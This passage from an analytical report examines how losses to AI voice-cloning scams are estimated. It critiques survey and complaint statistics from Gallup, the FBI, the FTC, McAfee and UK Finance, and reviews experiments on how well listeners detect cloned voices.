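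The totals can depend heavily on whether a few very large losses are reported. Among people aged 60 and over who reported a loss to the FTC in 2024, the 5% who lost more than $100,000 accounted for 68% of the money. Small categories are even more sensitive. The 135 AI-related cases of business email compromise average $224,000, so a single $10 million loss would account for a third of the total. If one more company reported a loss the size of Arup's US$26 million and mentioned AI, the total would nearly double.

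## Estimating unreported losses from surveys

Complaint totals exclude people who lost money and didn't report the loss to any authority. A survey can reach some of them because the pollster chooses whom to ask. The most detailed recent U.S. survey is Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), conducted with the Stop Scams Alliance, which raised the funding from banks, technology companies, phone companies and others. The survey estimated that adults lost $68 billion to scams in 2025, more than four times the $16 billion that victims reported to the FTC.

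### How Gallup reached $68 billion

In January and February 2026, Gallup questioned 5,173 adults from a panel that it recruits mostly by dialing random phone numbers. It asked whether a scammer had deceived them or someone in their household in 2025 into losing money or giving access to a financial account. After Gallup removed cases in which nobody lost money, 472 people had a scam to describe. For the national total it used only the scams in which the respondent was the victim:

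Total loss = share of adults scammed × number of adults × mean loss

0.058 × 267,241,508 × $4,371 ≈ $68 billion

In a sample of this size, 5.8% is about 300 people, who together lost roughly $1.3 million. Each respondent represents about 51,700 adults, and multiplying the $1.3 million by 51,700 gives the $68 billion.

Gallup estimated the sampling error with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing answers and recalculates the mean. This gave a 95% interval of $2,055 to $7,725 for the mean loss and $33 billion to $114 billion for the total. The true uncertainty is probably wider, because a bootstrap can only reuse the answers collected. For example, if nobody in the sample lost a million dollars, the interval doesn't reflect losses of that size.

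Some of the survey's rules make the total too low. Each household described only the scam that cost it the most that year, and the survey leaves out scams against children and companies' losses. The amounts are losses before any recovery, although in two-thirds of cases the victim got nothing back.

A survey's wording also affects how many victims it finds. Gallup found that 24% of adults had lost money to a scammer in their adult lives. In an AP-NORC poll, about 30% said scammers had got money or personal information out of them (*Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?*, Claims Journal, 2026).

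### A few answers carry most of the money

Across all 472 household cases, the mean loss was $5,578 but the median was $500. Malek Ash (2026) reports in *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* that the loss was $500 or less in 56% of cases. Even if each of those victims had lost the full $500, they would account for only 5% of the total lost.

Gallup also reports that half of the victims lost between $125 and $2,000. If that is the middle half, about 118 victims lost $2,000 or more, and they must account for at least 88% of the money lost. Losses are probably concentrated within this group too. Gallup's figures roughly fit a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses form a bell curve. Under that distribution, the 24 largest losses would account for about 70% of the money and the five largest for about 45%.

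*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains why this makes the total fragile. A sample that represents the population well can still represent the losses badly, because so few respondents come from the group that lost the most. Mistakes in the answers also don't cancel out. Someone who lost $500 can understate the loss by $500 at most, but can overstate it by any amount. If one of Gallup's respondents had lost $50,000 and typed an extra zero, the estimated national total would have risen by about $23 billion.

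Errors this large have happened. In a 2006 FTC survey of identity theft with about 5,000 respondents, the researchers threw out two answers, one of them a claim of $999,999 for "theft of intellectual property". Florêncio and Herley report that keeping both would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, tripling it. They also note that the FTC's estimate of identity theft losses fell from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006, then rose to $54 billion in 2008. Swings that large look more like noise than changes in crime, though crime may also have changed over those years.

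Florêncio and Herley suggest treating a high ratio of mean to median as a warning sign. The ratio is about 4 for American household wealth, and they argue that anything higher requires impractically large samples. Gallup's ratio is 11. Florêncio and Herley also advise readers to discard any estimate published without a median or another measure of concentration. Gallup did publish a median, which lets readers see how weak its total is.

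### Why 12% of $68 billion is not an estimate of deepfake losses

Gallup asked what each scam had involved, and 12% of respondents, or about 57 of the 472 cases, said it included AI or a deepfake. Americans' losses to deepfakes can't be estimated by taking 12% of $68 billion, which would give about $8 billion.

The main problem is that 12% is a share of cases and $68 billion is a sum of money. If each of the 57 victims lost the median $500, they would account for about 1% of the money, or $0.7 billion nationally. If they included the five costliest cases, their share could be 45% or more, or over $30 billion. Gallup doesn't report how much the 57 lost. In the FBI's data, the share of cases and the share of money differ by a factor of two. The 12% also includes victims who are other members of the household, but the $68 billion excludes their losses.

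Gallup also left respondents to decide whether the scammer had used AI, which it warns is hard to detect. The 57 answers come from only 1.1% of everyone surveyed, so a small number of false answers could matter a great deal. Florêncio and Herley point out that if 1% of people have had an experience and another 1% make it up, up to half of the positive answers are invented. Victims can also give false answers in good faith by wrongly blaming AI.

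Finally, a scam could count as involving AI without using an AI-generated voice, as with a fake shop that used AI-generated product photos. Only 45% of all the scams involved a phone call at any stage, and 15% began with one. If the 57 AI cases were typical, about 26 of them included a call, and in some of those the victim may have suspected AI only in the text messages or on the website.

### How much of the money gets reported

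A more direct way to estimate unreported losses from cloned voices is to start from complaints and divide by the share of losses that victims report. Gallup provides reporting rates. Victims told somebody in 79% of cases, usually a bank, but they told the FTC or federal law enforcement in only 13%. The rate rises with the loss:

| Loss | Share reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement |
|---|---|
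| Under $125 | 3% |
| $125 to $1,999 | 11% |
| $2,000 or more | 20% |
| All scams | 13% |

The overall rate of 13% suggests multiplying reported losses by 7.7, and the 20% rate suggests multiplying them by 5. The lower multiplier is better for sums of money. Suppose 87 people lose $100 each and tell nobody, while 13 people lose $10,000 each and all complain. Only 13% of victims complained, but the authorities know about $130,000 of the $138,700 lost. Multiplying the reported losses by 7.7 would give an estimate of about $1 million.

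The 20% rate also fits the national totals fairly well. Since nearly all the money in Gallup's survey comes from losses of $2,000 or more, victims should have reported about a fifth of the $68 billion, or $13.6 billion, to the authorities. That is reasonably close to the $16 billion in the FTC's database, which also includes reports from some state agencies and other organizations. The match is some evidence that the $68 billion isn't the result of one or two wild answers, though it doesn't make the figure precise.

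In *The Scam Economy*, the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, multiplies the FBI's entire loss total for 2025 by 7.1 and gets $148.2 billion. The multiplier comes from research in which 14% of financial fraud victims reported the crime to authorities, as the federation explained in an earlier release (Consumer Federation of America, 2026). The 14% is a share of victims, not of money lost, and it covers only individuals, while the FBI's total also includes companies' losses.

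The federation's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), says that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion", which is the FBI's $893 million multiplied by 7.1. The $148.2 billion already includes that money, because losses labeled as AI-enabled are also counted under the ordinary crime types.

The FTC's own adjustment shows how much depends on the victims with the largest losses. FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) draws on a study that compared customer records from nine of the agency's fraud cases with its complaint database. On average, 2.0% of the victims had complained in cases with a mean loss under $1,000, and 6.7% in cases with a higher mean loss. The agency applied these rates to the losses reported in 2024:

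- **High estimate.** It divided the $154 million from losses under $1,000 by 2.0%, and the $12.6 billion from larger losses by 6.7%. The result was $195.9 billion, of which people aged 60 and over lost $81.5 billion.
- **Low estimate.** It assumed that everyone who lost $10,000 or more had complained, and kept the other rates. The result was $31.3 billion, of which older people lost $10.1 billion.

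The two estimates differ sixfold because they assume different reporting rates for losses of $10,000 or more. Those losses made up 93% of the money reported, but none of the nine cases had a mean loss that high, so the study couldn't measure how often they are reported. The low estimate is surely too low, because some people who lose $10,000 tell nobody. The high estimate may be too high if people who lose their savings complain more often than people who lose $2,000.

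Gallup's 20% reporting rate is well above the FTC's 6.7%. Gallup relied on what people said they or their relatives had done, and some may have counted a call to the bank's fraud line or an unfinished form as a report. The FTC's source checked names against records, but only for nine cases, whose victims may not be typical.

### Scaling up the reported voice losses

According to the FBI's data, reported losses from cloned-voice calls totaled between $5 million and $59 million in 2025, excluding investment fraud. About $30 million of the upper figure is from business email compromise. Gallup and the FTC measured how often consumers report fraud, so their reporting rates properly apply only to the other $29 million, which people lost to romance fraud, distress calls, extortion and government impersonation.

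| Share of losses assumed to reach the FBI | Multiplier | From $5 million | From $29 million | From $59 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, as in the FTC's low estimate for losses of $10,000 or more | 1 | $5 million | $29 million | $59 million |
| 20%, Gallup's rate for losses of $2,000 or more | 5 | $25 million | $145 million | $295 million |
| 13%, Gallup's rate for all scams | 7.7 | $38 million | $223 million | $454 million |
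| 11%, the 20% rate without reports made only to the FTC | 9.1 | $45 million | $264 million | $536 million |
| 6.7%, the FTC's rate for losses of $1,000 or more | 15 | $75 million | $433 million | $881 million |

The 11% row accounts for people who complain only to the FTC and so don't appear in the FBI's total. Gallup found that 7% of all scams were reported to federal law enforcement, compared with 13% for federal law enforcement and the FTC together. If victims with large losses divide their complaints in the same way, the 20% falls to about 11%.

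The 20% and 11% rows are the most suitable for individuals because the losses are large, averaging about $30,000 in AI-related complaints of confidence and romance fraud. The two rows give a range of $25 million to $264 million. The true figure is more likely to be in the lower half, because the top of the range is based on a $29 million figure that assumes a cloned voice in every AI-related case of four kinds of fraud, including those carried out entirely by text. Gallup's 20% rate is also uncertain, because it comes from about 24 reported cases among roughly 118 costly ones. Sampling error alone could put the rate anywhere from 12% to 28%, which would change the $25 million estimate to $42 million or $18 million.

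Companies' losses are additional, and no survey here gives a reporting rate for them. The New York indictment suggests that the FBI's $30 million figure leaves out a large amount of losses, so the last column may be too low in some rows.

Dividing by a reporting rate corrects only for cases that went unreported. It assumes that those cases resemble the reported ones, so it scales up false claims of cloning along with true ones. If only 23% of the distress callers used a clone, as in the invented example about testimony, the $25 million falls to about $6 million. Counting victims who never noticed the clone would raise the figure, but no reporting rate accounts for them.

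The largest sum in the table, $881 million, is only 1.3% of Gallup's total for all scams. Investment fraud could raise that share. Victims reported $632 million in AI-related investment losses to the FBI, which at a 20% reporting rate would mean actual losses of over $3 billion, but nobody knows how much of that began with a cloned celebrity voice.

### Where "one in four" and "77%" come from

Two of the most repeated statistics about cloned voices come from *Beware the Artificial Impostor* (2023) by McAfee, which sells security software. McAfee found that a quarter of adults had experience of an AI voice scam and that 77% of victims had lost money.

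In April 2023, a market research firm working for McAfee emailed invitations to an online questionnaire, and 7,054 adults completed it, about 1,000 in each of seven countries. The question was "Have you or someone you know experienced an AI Voice Scam?" Ten percent said it had happened to them and 15% said it had happened to someone they knew, which add up to the "one in four" figure.

Including acquaintances inflates the figure, because many people can know about the same case. If one adult in 100 gets such a call and tells 15 others, up to 16% of adults can truthfully answer yes. The international average also depends on which countries McAfee chose. In India 47% said yes, while the average for the other six countries was about 21%. As in the Gallup survey, respondents decided for themselves whether the voice was synthetic. An "experience" can also be a call that someone hung up on, but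 later in the report McAfee describes one in four adults as having been "impacted".

The 77% has a different denominator. McAfee applies it to "all victims" without saying how many there were or who qualified. If they were the 10% who said it had happened to them, about 540 of roughly 700 people lost money. McAfee's press release kept the word "victims", but the headline of Entrepreneur's *Your Next Scam Call Could Sound Exactly Like Your Child* says "77% of People Who Received One Lost Money", which makes the figure a success rate per call. People who hang up at once have also received a call, but many of them wouldn't call themselves victims or know that a clone was involved. In the survey by Heiding and colleagues, at most 36% said they would or might comply with a supposed relative in distress, and far fewer people pay than say they might.

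The McAfee figures are implausible when compared with Gallup's, even with the narrower denominator. In the United States, 14% of McAfee's respondents said an AI voice scam had happened to them. If 77% of those lost money, about 11% of American adults had lost money to a cloned voice by April 2023. Almost three years later, Gallup found that 24% had ever lost money to a scam of any kind. For both to be right, nearly half of all American scam victims would have lost money to a cloned voice by the spring of 2023, when McAfee itself was calling the threat new.

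McAfee's figures for the size of losses are no more reliable. The main report says more than a third of victims lost over $1,000. Its US fact sheet says more than a third lost *up to* $1,000. These could both be true because the documents cover different groups, but the similar wording suggests that one is a mistake.

### Checking a new figure

These checks take a few minutes and would have caught most of the errors above.

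- Find the exact question and see whether it includes friends and relatives, failed attempts, or uses of AI other than voice.
- Find the denominator of every percentage. It could be all adults, people who got a call, or people who paid.
- Work out how many respondents are behind the figure. A percentage of a small subgroup may come from 50 people.
- Compare the mean loss with the median. If the mean is more than about four times as high, a few answers drive the total. If the publisher gives no median, disregard the total.
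- Make sure nobody has multiplied a share of cases by a sum of money.
- If the figure includes a correction for underreporting, look for the original sum and for the reporting rate among people with large losses.
- Ask who decided that the voice was synthetic, and how they could tell.
- Check whether the figure is a count or a forecast. Deloitte's often-quoted $40 billion for AI-enabled fraud is a forecast.
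- Compare the figure with a total that ought to contain it, such as losses to all scams in the same country and year.

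## Testing whether cloned voices have raised impersonation losses

Correcting for underreporting gives a rough estimate of how much money went to callers who may have used a cloned voice, but not of how much cloning added to losses. One test is whether fraud that relies on a trusted voice has grown since cloning became cheap, around 2022 or 2023. Britain is a good place to start, because its banks have sorted authorised payment fraud into the same eight types since 2020.

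### What British banks recorded

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) gives the number of cases in which customers lost money and the sums they lost before any recovery. A case is one account, not one person. Victims have a good reason to tell their bank, since banks refund most of them. Counting these cases doesn't require anyone to decide whether the caller used AI. The averages in this table are losses divided by cases.

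| Year | Bank or police impersonation, cases | Bank or police impersonation, loss | Average loss | Other impersonation, loss | CEO fraud, loss | Investment fraud, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 21,177 | £90.9m | £4,300 | £55.8m | £4.8m | £109.4m |
| 2021 | 29,406 | £137.3m | £4,700 | £77.5m | £12.7m | £171.7m |
| 2022 | 16,948 | £109.8m | £6,500 | £67.8m | £13.4m | £114.1m |
| 2023 | 10,594 | £78.9m | £7,400 | £57.3m | £11.6m | £107.8m |
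| 2024 | 7,789 | £67.9m | £8,700 | £37.2m | £11.9m | £158.1m |
| 2025 | 6,016 | £55.5m | £9,200 | £36.9m | £5.6m | £221.5m |

Losses to criminals posing as the victim's bank or the police fell by 60% between 2021 and 2025, and cases fell by 80%. Fraud peaked in 2021, during the pandemic, so measuring from that year makes the fall larger. But even compared with 2020, losses in 2025 were 39% lower and cases were 72% lower.

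CEO fraud, in which the criminal poses as a company's boss, fell from 461 cases in 2021 to 197 in 2025. Losses are less informative than case counts, because a single fraud the size of Arup's would exceed the total for any year in the table. The foreword calls the 2025 loss a record low, but the report's tables show a lower loss for 2020.

Neither type is a perfect test of voice cloning. A customer doesn't know how her bank's fraud department sounds, so the caller only needs a plausible voice, not a particular person's. Synthetic speech could still help fraudsters by replacing paid callers or hiding an accent. A clone would be more useful in CEO fraud, but UK Finance describes that as carried out by email and doesn't mention calls.

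The fall in losses also doesn't prove that voice cloning added nothing, because losses might have fallen further without it. Losses from CEO fraud and the two kinds of impersonation totalled £98 million in 2025, or 17% of losses from all authorised payment fraud, and the amount cloning added to them can't exceed that total. This limit doesn't cover investment scams, romance scams or cash handed to couriers.

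UK Finance thinks advertising campaigns and warnings during payment probably caused the fall in bank and police impersonation. It represents the banks that paid for much of this work, so it has an interest in that explanation. Still, the pattern across the eight types of fraud supports it. Invoice fraud, in which a criminal often intercepts emails and changes the account details on a bill, fell from 4,330 cases in 2021 to 2,305 in 2025. In invoice fraud, CEO fraud and both kinds of impersonation, the victim means to pay someone genuine but the money goes to a stranger's account, which confirmation of payee can sometimes catch. Losses have grown in the other four types (purchase, investment, romance and advance fee scams), where the victim means to pay the person who turns out to be the criminal. Whether a type of fraud shrank or grew seems to depend more on how the payment works than on whether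 the criminal has to sound like someone else.

### Why the average loss doubled

In the British data, the average loss to bank or police impersonation roughly doubled between 2021 and 2025. This figure does look like evidence that better voices have made callers more persuasive.

More than half of the increase comes from victims making more payments. They made 2.1 payments per case in 2021 and 3.2 in 2025, while the average payment rose from about £2,200 to £2,900. Callers may now keep victims under their influence for longer, or they may split the money into smaller sums to avoid the bank's checks. Inflation explains a little of the rise in payment size.

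The average loss per case can also double without any single fraud getting bigger. Banks recorded 23,390 fewer cases in 2025 than in 2021, and customers lost £81.8 million less, which is about £3,500 for each case in the decline. If the warnings mostly stopped quick frauds of about that size and didn't stop the elaborate ones, the remaining cases would average £9,200.

Over the same four years, the average loss fell from about £3,000 to £2,000 for the other impersonation type, which covers callers posing as utilities, phone companies or government departments. It is hard to see why synthetic speech would help someone posing as the bank but not someone posing as the tax office. The average for the two types together barely changed, from £3,861 in 2021 to £3,779 in 2025. These numbers fit a change in which frauds succeed, or in how banks sort cases between the two types, better than a change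 in how persuasive the callers are.

UK Finance's table for other impersonation contains a mistake that could affect further analysis. The losses from personal accounts for 2020 to 2023 are identical to the refunds for those years, so someone seems to have copied the wrong row. The totals used here look sound, because the eight types add up to the published national total.

### Whether criminals switched to other frauds

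Total authorised losses barely changed, from £583.2 million in 2021 to £576.4 million in 2025. Losses from the four shrinking types fell by £145 million, while losses from the four growing types rose by £138 million. The similar size of these changes is not enough to show that the same criminals switched methods.

The timing only partly fits a switch by criminals from impersonation to investment or purchase scams. By 2023, losses in the shrinking types had fallen by £86 million, but losses in the growing types had also fallen, by £37 million. Nearly all the growth came in the next two years. Some criminals probably switched, but that doesn't explain the early fall in impersonation losses.

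Criminals may also have kept the phone call but changed how they take the money. UK Finance has intelligence that criminals trick customers into revealing one-time passcodes, then use them to make card purchases or register a digital wallet. If a caller does this by posing as the bank, the loss counts as unauthorised card fraud, not impersonation. Losses from remote card purchases rose by £63 million between 2023 and 2025, while losses to bank and police impersonation fell by £23 million. If callers posing as the bank caused just over a third of the card increase, impersonation losses didn't really fall in those two years. This change can't explain the larger fall between 2021 and 2023, when remote card losses also fell.

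Investment fraud is the best candidate for a large AI effect in Britain. Losses doubled in two years, and UK Finance says fraudulent adverts and social media posts are driving them. Some of those adverts may use a celebrity's cloned voice. Which? (2026), a British consumer group, attributes the overall rise in authorised fraud to "the growing sophistication of AI-driven scams". It points in particular to transfers abroad and between accounts at the same bank, which the reimbursement rule doesn't cover. Losses through those routes rose by £22 million in 2025, about a quarter of the total increase. But criminals trying to avoid the stricter checks on other payments would also prefer those routes, whether or not they used AI.

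In the FBI's data, AI was involved in 7.3% of reported American investment losses. If the same share held in Britain, losses involving AI would be roughly £16 million, about a seventh of the increase since 2023. The real share could be higher if people failed to notice that adverts were synthetic, but some victims would have invested after seeing an ordinary advert. Investment scams can also take years to come to light, so the 2025 losses include frauds that began well before then.

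### The opposite trend in the United States

American losses to impersonation have gone up. FBI figures show that people aged 60 and over reported losing $208 million to criminals posing as government officials in 2024 and $413 million in 2025. Everyone else's losses rose by a similar proportion, 95%.

Some news coverage links this rise to AI. GovExec's *Scammers posing as federal officials drive complaints up* (2026) says AI fueled some of the scams. FEDagent's *Cyber Scams Impersonating U.S. Officials Nearly Double in 2025* says many of the scams started in overseas call centers and used phone calls, texts and AI-generated voice messages. But total losses rose by $392 million, and losses in complaints that mention AI were $7.1 million, less than 2% of the increase even if all of them were new in 2025. AI voices could be the main cause only if nearly all the victims who heard one didn't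 recognize it or didn't mention it in their complaints.

Other types of fraud that the FBI tracks grew at very different rates:

| Crime type | Loss in 2023 | Loss in 2024 | Loss in 2025 | Change in loss, 2024 to 2025 | Change in complaints, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government impersonation | $394m | $406m | $798m | +97% | +87% |
| Lottery, sweepstakes and inheritance | $95m | $102m | $194m | +90% | +52% |
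| Tech and customer support | $925m | $1,465m | $2,135m | +46% | +33% |
| Confidence and romance | $653m | $672m | $929m | +38% | +29% |
| Investment | $4,570m | $6,571m | $8,649m | +32% | +52% |
| Business email compromise | $2,947m | $2,770m | $3,047m | +10% | +16% |

Business email compromise is the type of fraud in which sounding like a particular person helps most, but its losses grew the least, rising only 3% from 2023 to 2025. Losses to fake lotteries and inheritances, where the victim has no voice to recognize, grew almost as fast as losses to government impersonation. If cloned voices were driving the American figures, losses should have grown faster in the types where sounding like a particular person helps more.

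The timing also fits poorly with cloning as the cause. Losses to government impersonation rose by just 3% in 2024, when cheap cloning was already available, and then doubled in 2025. If the tools only became good enough for live calls in 2025, losses to fake executives should have jumped that year as well.

Part of the increase probably reflects a change in who complains to the FBI. Complaints to the FBI about government impersonation rose by 87% in 2025, while reports of the same fraud to the FTC rose by 40%. If the FTC's rate is closer to the real growth, more than half of the additional FBI complaints came from victims who would not have gone to the FBI in earlier years. Texts about unpaid road tolls pushed up the FTC's count and may have pushed up the FBI's too, but they explain little of the money lost. Toll scams usually involve small payments, so a large number of them should have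 lowered the average loss, but it rose slightly, from $23,400 to $24,600.

Voice cloning is available in both Britain and the United States, so it can't alone explain why impersonation losses nearly doubled in the United States and fell in Britain. In 2025, American losses to government impersonation were 1.97 times their 2024 level, and British losses to the two kinds of impersonation were 0.88 times theirs. If cloning multiplied losses by the same factor in both countries, dividing the American ratio by the British one cancels that factor, whatever its size, and leaves a 2.2-fold gap that must have another cause. Differences in payment controls and in reporting are the obvious candidates.

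This comparison doesn't rule out a harmful effect of cloning in both countries. British banks' checks might have offset it, or clones might do more damage where banks check less. The categories also don't match exactly. For example, the FBI doesn't count fake bank staff as government impersonation. Many of those cases probably fall under account takeovers by people posing as a financial institution's support staff, which cost victims $359.7 million in 2025. The American figures come from people's reports to the police, while the British figures come from banks' records.

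### Distress calls

Family distress calls would be a better test, because the caller has to pass as someone the victim knows well, but neither country's main figures track them over time. None of UK Finance's eight types specifically covers people posing as relatives, and its description of other impersonation mentions only organizations. The FBI gives no figure for distress scams before 2025. That year's $5 million in losses is about 0.5% of its confidence and romance category, so losses from distress calls could have tripled without visibly changing the category's total.

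Santander (2026), a large bank, reports that "Hi Dad" scams, in which a criminal poses as the victim's child, took £160,000 from its UK customers in the first half of 2026. Men who bank with Santander lost £22 million to all authorised scams in that period, so "Hi Dad" scams cost less than 1% as much. These scams often use text messages, so the share involving a voice is smaller still. Six months of data from one bank can't show a trend, but it suggests that even a sharp rise in family impersonation would be hard to see in national totals.

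Police in Japan have long kept separate figures for "it's me" fraud, in which a caller poses as a relative. Figures like these could show whether losses rose when voice cloning arrived, as long as the police kept the same definition and counted callers who posed as relatives separately from those who posed as officials.

### The case for a large effect

The strongest recent evidence for growth comes from Lloyds (2026), another British bank, whose customers lost an average of £3,516 to impersonation scams in the year to June, up 10%. Cases fell by 3%, so total losses rose by about 7%. Cases involving fake police or bank staff rose by 4% over the year, and by 18% in the second quarter compared with the same quarter of 2025. Cases involving the tax authority rose by 63%. This may be a turning point after four years of decline, but Lloyds gives no sign that synthetic voices caused it, and scammers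 posing as tax officials or bank clerks don't need to clone a voice the victim knows.

The national figures for the first half of 2026 are ambiguous. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that authorised losses rose by 22% from a year earlier to £316 million, but gives no separate figure for impersonation. Subtracting the losses it lists for investment, purchase and advance fee scams leaves about £90 million for romance scams, invoice fraud, CEO fraud and impersonation. Together, those types cost £178.5 million in all of 2025, so their combined losses continued at almost the same rate.

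Less reassuringly, recorded losses from frauds that began with a call or text have risen. These frauds accounted for 33% of losses in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter, or about £104 million. For 2025, UK Finance put the share at 28%, or about £81 million per half-year. The rise may simply reflect banks getting better at identifying how a fraud began, since they couldn't tell for 24% of the money lost in 2025.

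The same problem affects the earlier decline. The share of losses that began with a call or text fell from 45% in 2022 to 28% in 2025, which suggests a drop from £218 million to £161 million. But the share of unknown origin rose from 4% to 24% over the same period. If frauds of unknown origin resembled the rest, losses from calls and texts fell only from about £227 million to £212 million. Phone fraud as a whole may therefore have fallen much less than the impersonation figures suggest, perhaps because callers switched to selling fake investments.

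Automation could also be raising the number of attempts while banks block more of them. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, says in its foreword to UK Finance's report that scam attempts at nine British institutions rose by 62% in 2025. Authorised fraud cases across the industry rose by only 7%. If the nine institutions are typical, the share of attempts that succeeded fell by about a third. BioCatch attributes the increase in attempts to more social engineering, which means manipulating people instead of systems, and says purchase, investment and romance scams rose sharply. Its figures don't separate calls from other approaches or show how many attempts used AI.

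Experiments measure persuasion more directly, but they are hard to make realistic. The people who told Heiding and colleagues that they would or might comply with a supposed relative in distress knew they were answering a survey. Real victims are frightened, which could make them more likely to pay, but they can also hang up or phone the relative, and their bank may stop the transfer. Even with a perfectly measured compliance rate for AI calls, estimating the added loss would also require the rate for a human impersonator using the same script.

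Comparing scam groups that buy AI tools with groups that don't has a different weakness, because larger groups may be more likely to buy them. Suppose 100 large groups take $4 million each and 100 small ones take $500,000 each, whatever tools they use. If 80 of the large groups and 20 of the small ones buy AI tools, the buyers average $3.3 million and the others $1.2 million. The buyers take nearly three times as much even though the tools have no effect on their takings. Following the same groups before and after they buy would help, but a group may buy AI tools at the same time as it hires callers and expands for other reasons.

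### Data that would settle the matter

The most useful data would come from recordings of both successful and failed scam calls. Specialists could test a random sample for synthetic speech, then compare how often callers using cloned voices and human impersonators got paid, for the same type of fraud and similar victims. The failed calls are essential because recordings of successful calls alone would show how common clones are among successful frauds, but not whether they work better than human impersonators.

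Such a study would have to be large, and a few dozen recordings from press stories would not be enough. Suppose 1% of calls by human impersonators and 1.5% of calls with a cloned voice end in a payment. That difference would raise losses per call by half, but researchers would need roughly 7,700 calls of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

Investigators could find an answer with less work by using the accounts of a call center that police have raided. If the records show when the ring started using clones, investigators could compare its calls, payments and takings per caller before and after that date to see whether cloning brought in more money or only saved on wages. Records from several rings that adopted the tools at different times would help, because a change in bank controls or in the season couldn't then explain all the differences.

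To test this for whole countries, researchers would need police and banks to publish monthly losses to distress scams, separating phone calls from texts and impersonated relatives from impersonated officials. Cloning tools don't become equally good in every language at once, so researchers could then compare languages. If losses to phone calls rose in each language soon after convincing clones became available in it, and losses to texts didn't, that would be good evidence that cloning had increased losses. Complaint forms could also include questions about whether the victim recognized the voice and whether a recording exists, instead of relying on victims to mention AI.

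## How well people and software recognise a cloned voice

Testing recorded scam calls for synthetic speech requires a reliable way to tell it from real speech. People who answer the phone need one too, and they have to judge the voice during the call.

### Recognising a clone by ear

In a distress call, a clone has to sound both human and like a particular person. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested these separately, using ElevenLabs clones of 220 Americans. In the identity test, 304 listeners heard two clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking. The researchers didn't tell them that some voices might be synthetic. In the second test, 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the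 real voices, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) ran a larger identity test with 1,290 listeners, using the voices of 100 American public figures and clones from Cartesia, another commercial service. The table gives the share of "same person" answers in both identity tests.

| Pair of clips | Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | Tang and Groh (average) |
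|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of the same person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 11% | 26% |

Tang and Groh's listeners thought that a clone and its real speaker were different people in 41% of their answers. They made the same mistake with 31% of the pairs in which both recordings were real, so the clone accounts for only about ten percentage points. The real recordings came from different interviews and podcasts, and people don't sound the same every time they speak. In 78% of the answers, the listener couldn't name the speaker.

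The bottom row is a rough guide to what a criminal could achieve without a clone. Compared with a stranger's voice, a clone raised the share of "same person" answers by 33 percentage points in one study and 72 in the other. The clone's advantage is probably smaller in a real distress call, because the strangers in these experiments weren't trying to imitate anyone and no sobbing or bad phone line disguised their voices.

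Cloned voices can sound almost as human as real ones. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played real voices and ElevenLabs clones to 50 people, who judged 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones to be human. When another 50 people heard the same clips mixed with AI voices that weren't modelled on anyone, the figures were 72% and 70%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from all the clips, which took away some clues that listeners might have used.

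How often listeners recognised real speech as human also depended on the fakes they heard with it. They judged the same real recordings to be human 81% of the time when the fakes were generic AI voices, which were less convincing, but only 62% of the time when the fakes were clones.

That result makes the largest recent study harder to interpret. For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online game with fakes from 138 speech systems. Players spotted 71.2% of the fakes, almost as many as the 72.9% in a 2021 version of the game, but recognised only 64.1% of the real clips, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust genuine speech. They may be right, but better fakes in the game could also have made players doubt the real clips. The real clips had changed too, since some came from a collection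 that didn't exist in 2021.

The 71.2% figure overstates how well people would do against a criminal with a current tool, because many of the 138 systems are old or unconvincing. Players caught only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, which is close to Barrington and colleagues' result. Older figures overstate detection for the same reason. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) found in *Warning* that listeners caught 73% of fakes, but those fakes came from an earlier open model that imitated one speaker in English and one in Mandarin.

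Practice helps a little at best. Players of Müller and Choong's game got 67% of answers right in their first five rounds and 71% after fifteen, though some of the weaker players may have stopped playing. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 30 Mandarin speakers about 12 minutes of labelled examples, but the listeners' ability to tell cloned voices from real ones didn't improve significantly.

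### What the experiments leave out

None of these listeners believed that a relative was in danger. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) gave 30 people a simple memory task to do while judging cloned newsreaders' voices, and found that the task didn't generally make them less accurate. But a memory task is a poor substitute for the distress of hearing a relative cry.

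In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played bank, tax and prize scams to 22 people, who correctly identified the speaker as human or AI only 37.5% of the time. That is well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the clues people relied on, such as pauses and filler words, misled them. But the experiment used only two human and two synthetic voices, and neither synthetic voice was a clone.

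Listeners in experiments also have advantages over victims, who answer the phone with no warning that the voice may be fake. Most of these listeners know that some of the clips, often about half, are fake, and many can replay a clip before answering.

A grandmother knows her grandson's voice, whereas most listeners in laboratory studies hear strangers. Familiarity should help, but there is little evidence on how much. Gohsen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people who knew a university professor recognised a clone of the professor's voice as fake in only 37% of cases. They could also answer "no idea", so the figure doesn't mean they did worse than guessing.

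The people most at risk from distress calls are also missing from much of this research. Müller and Choong found no meaningful trend with age, but their analysis covers only ages 18 to 49. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier study in which older people were easier to fool. The Dominican ring's victims were 84 on average, an age at which hearing loss is common.

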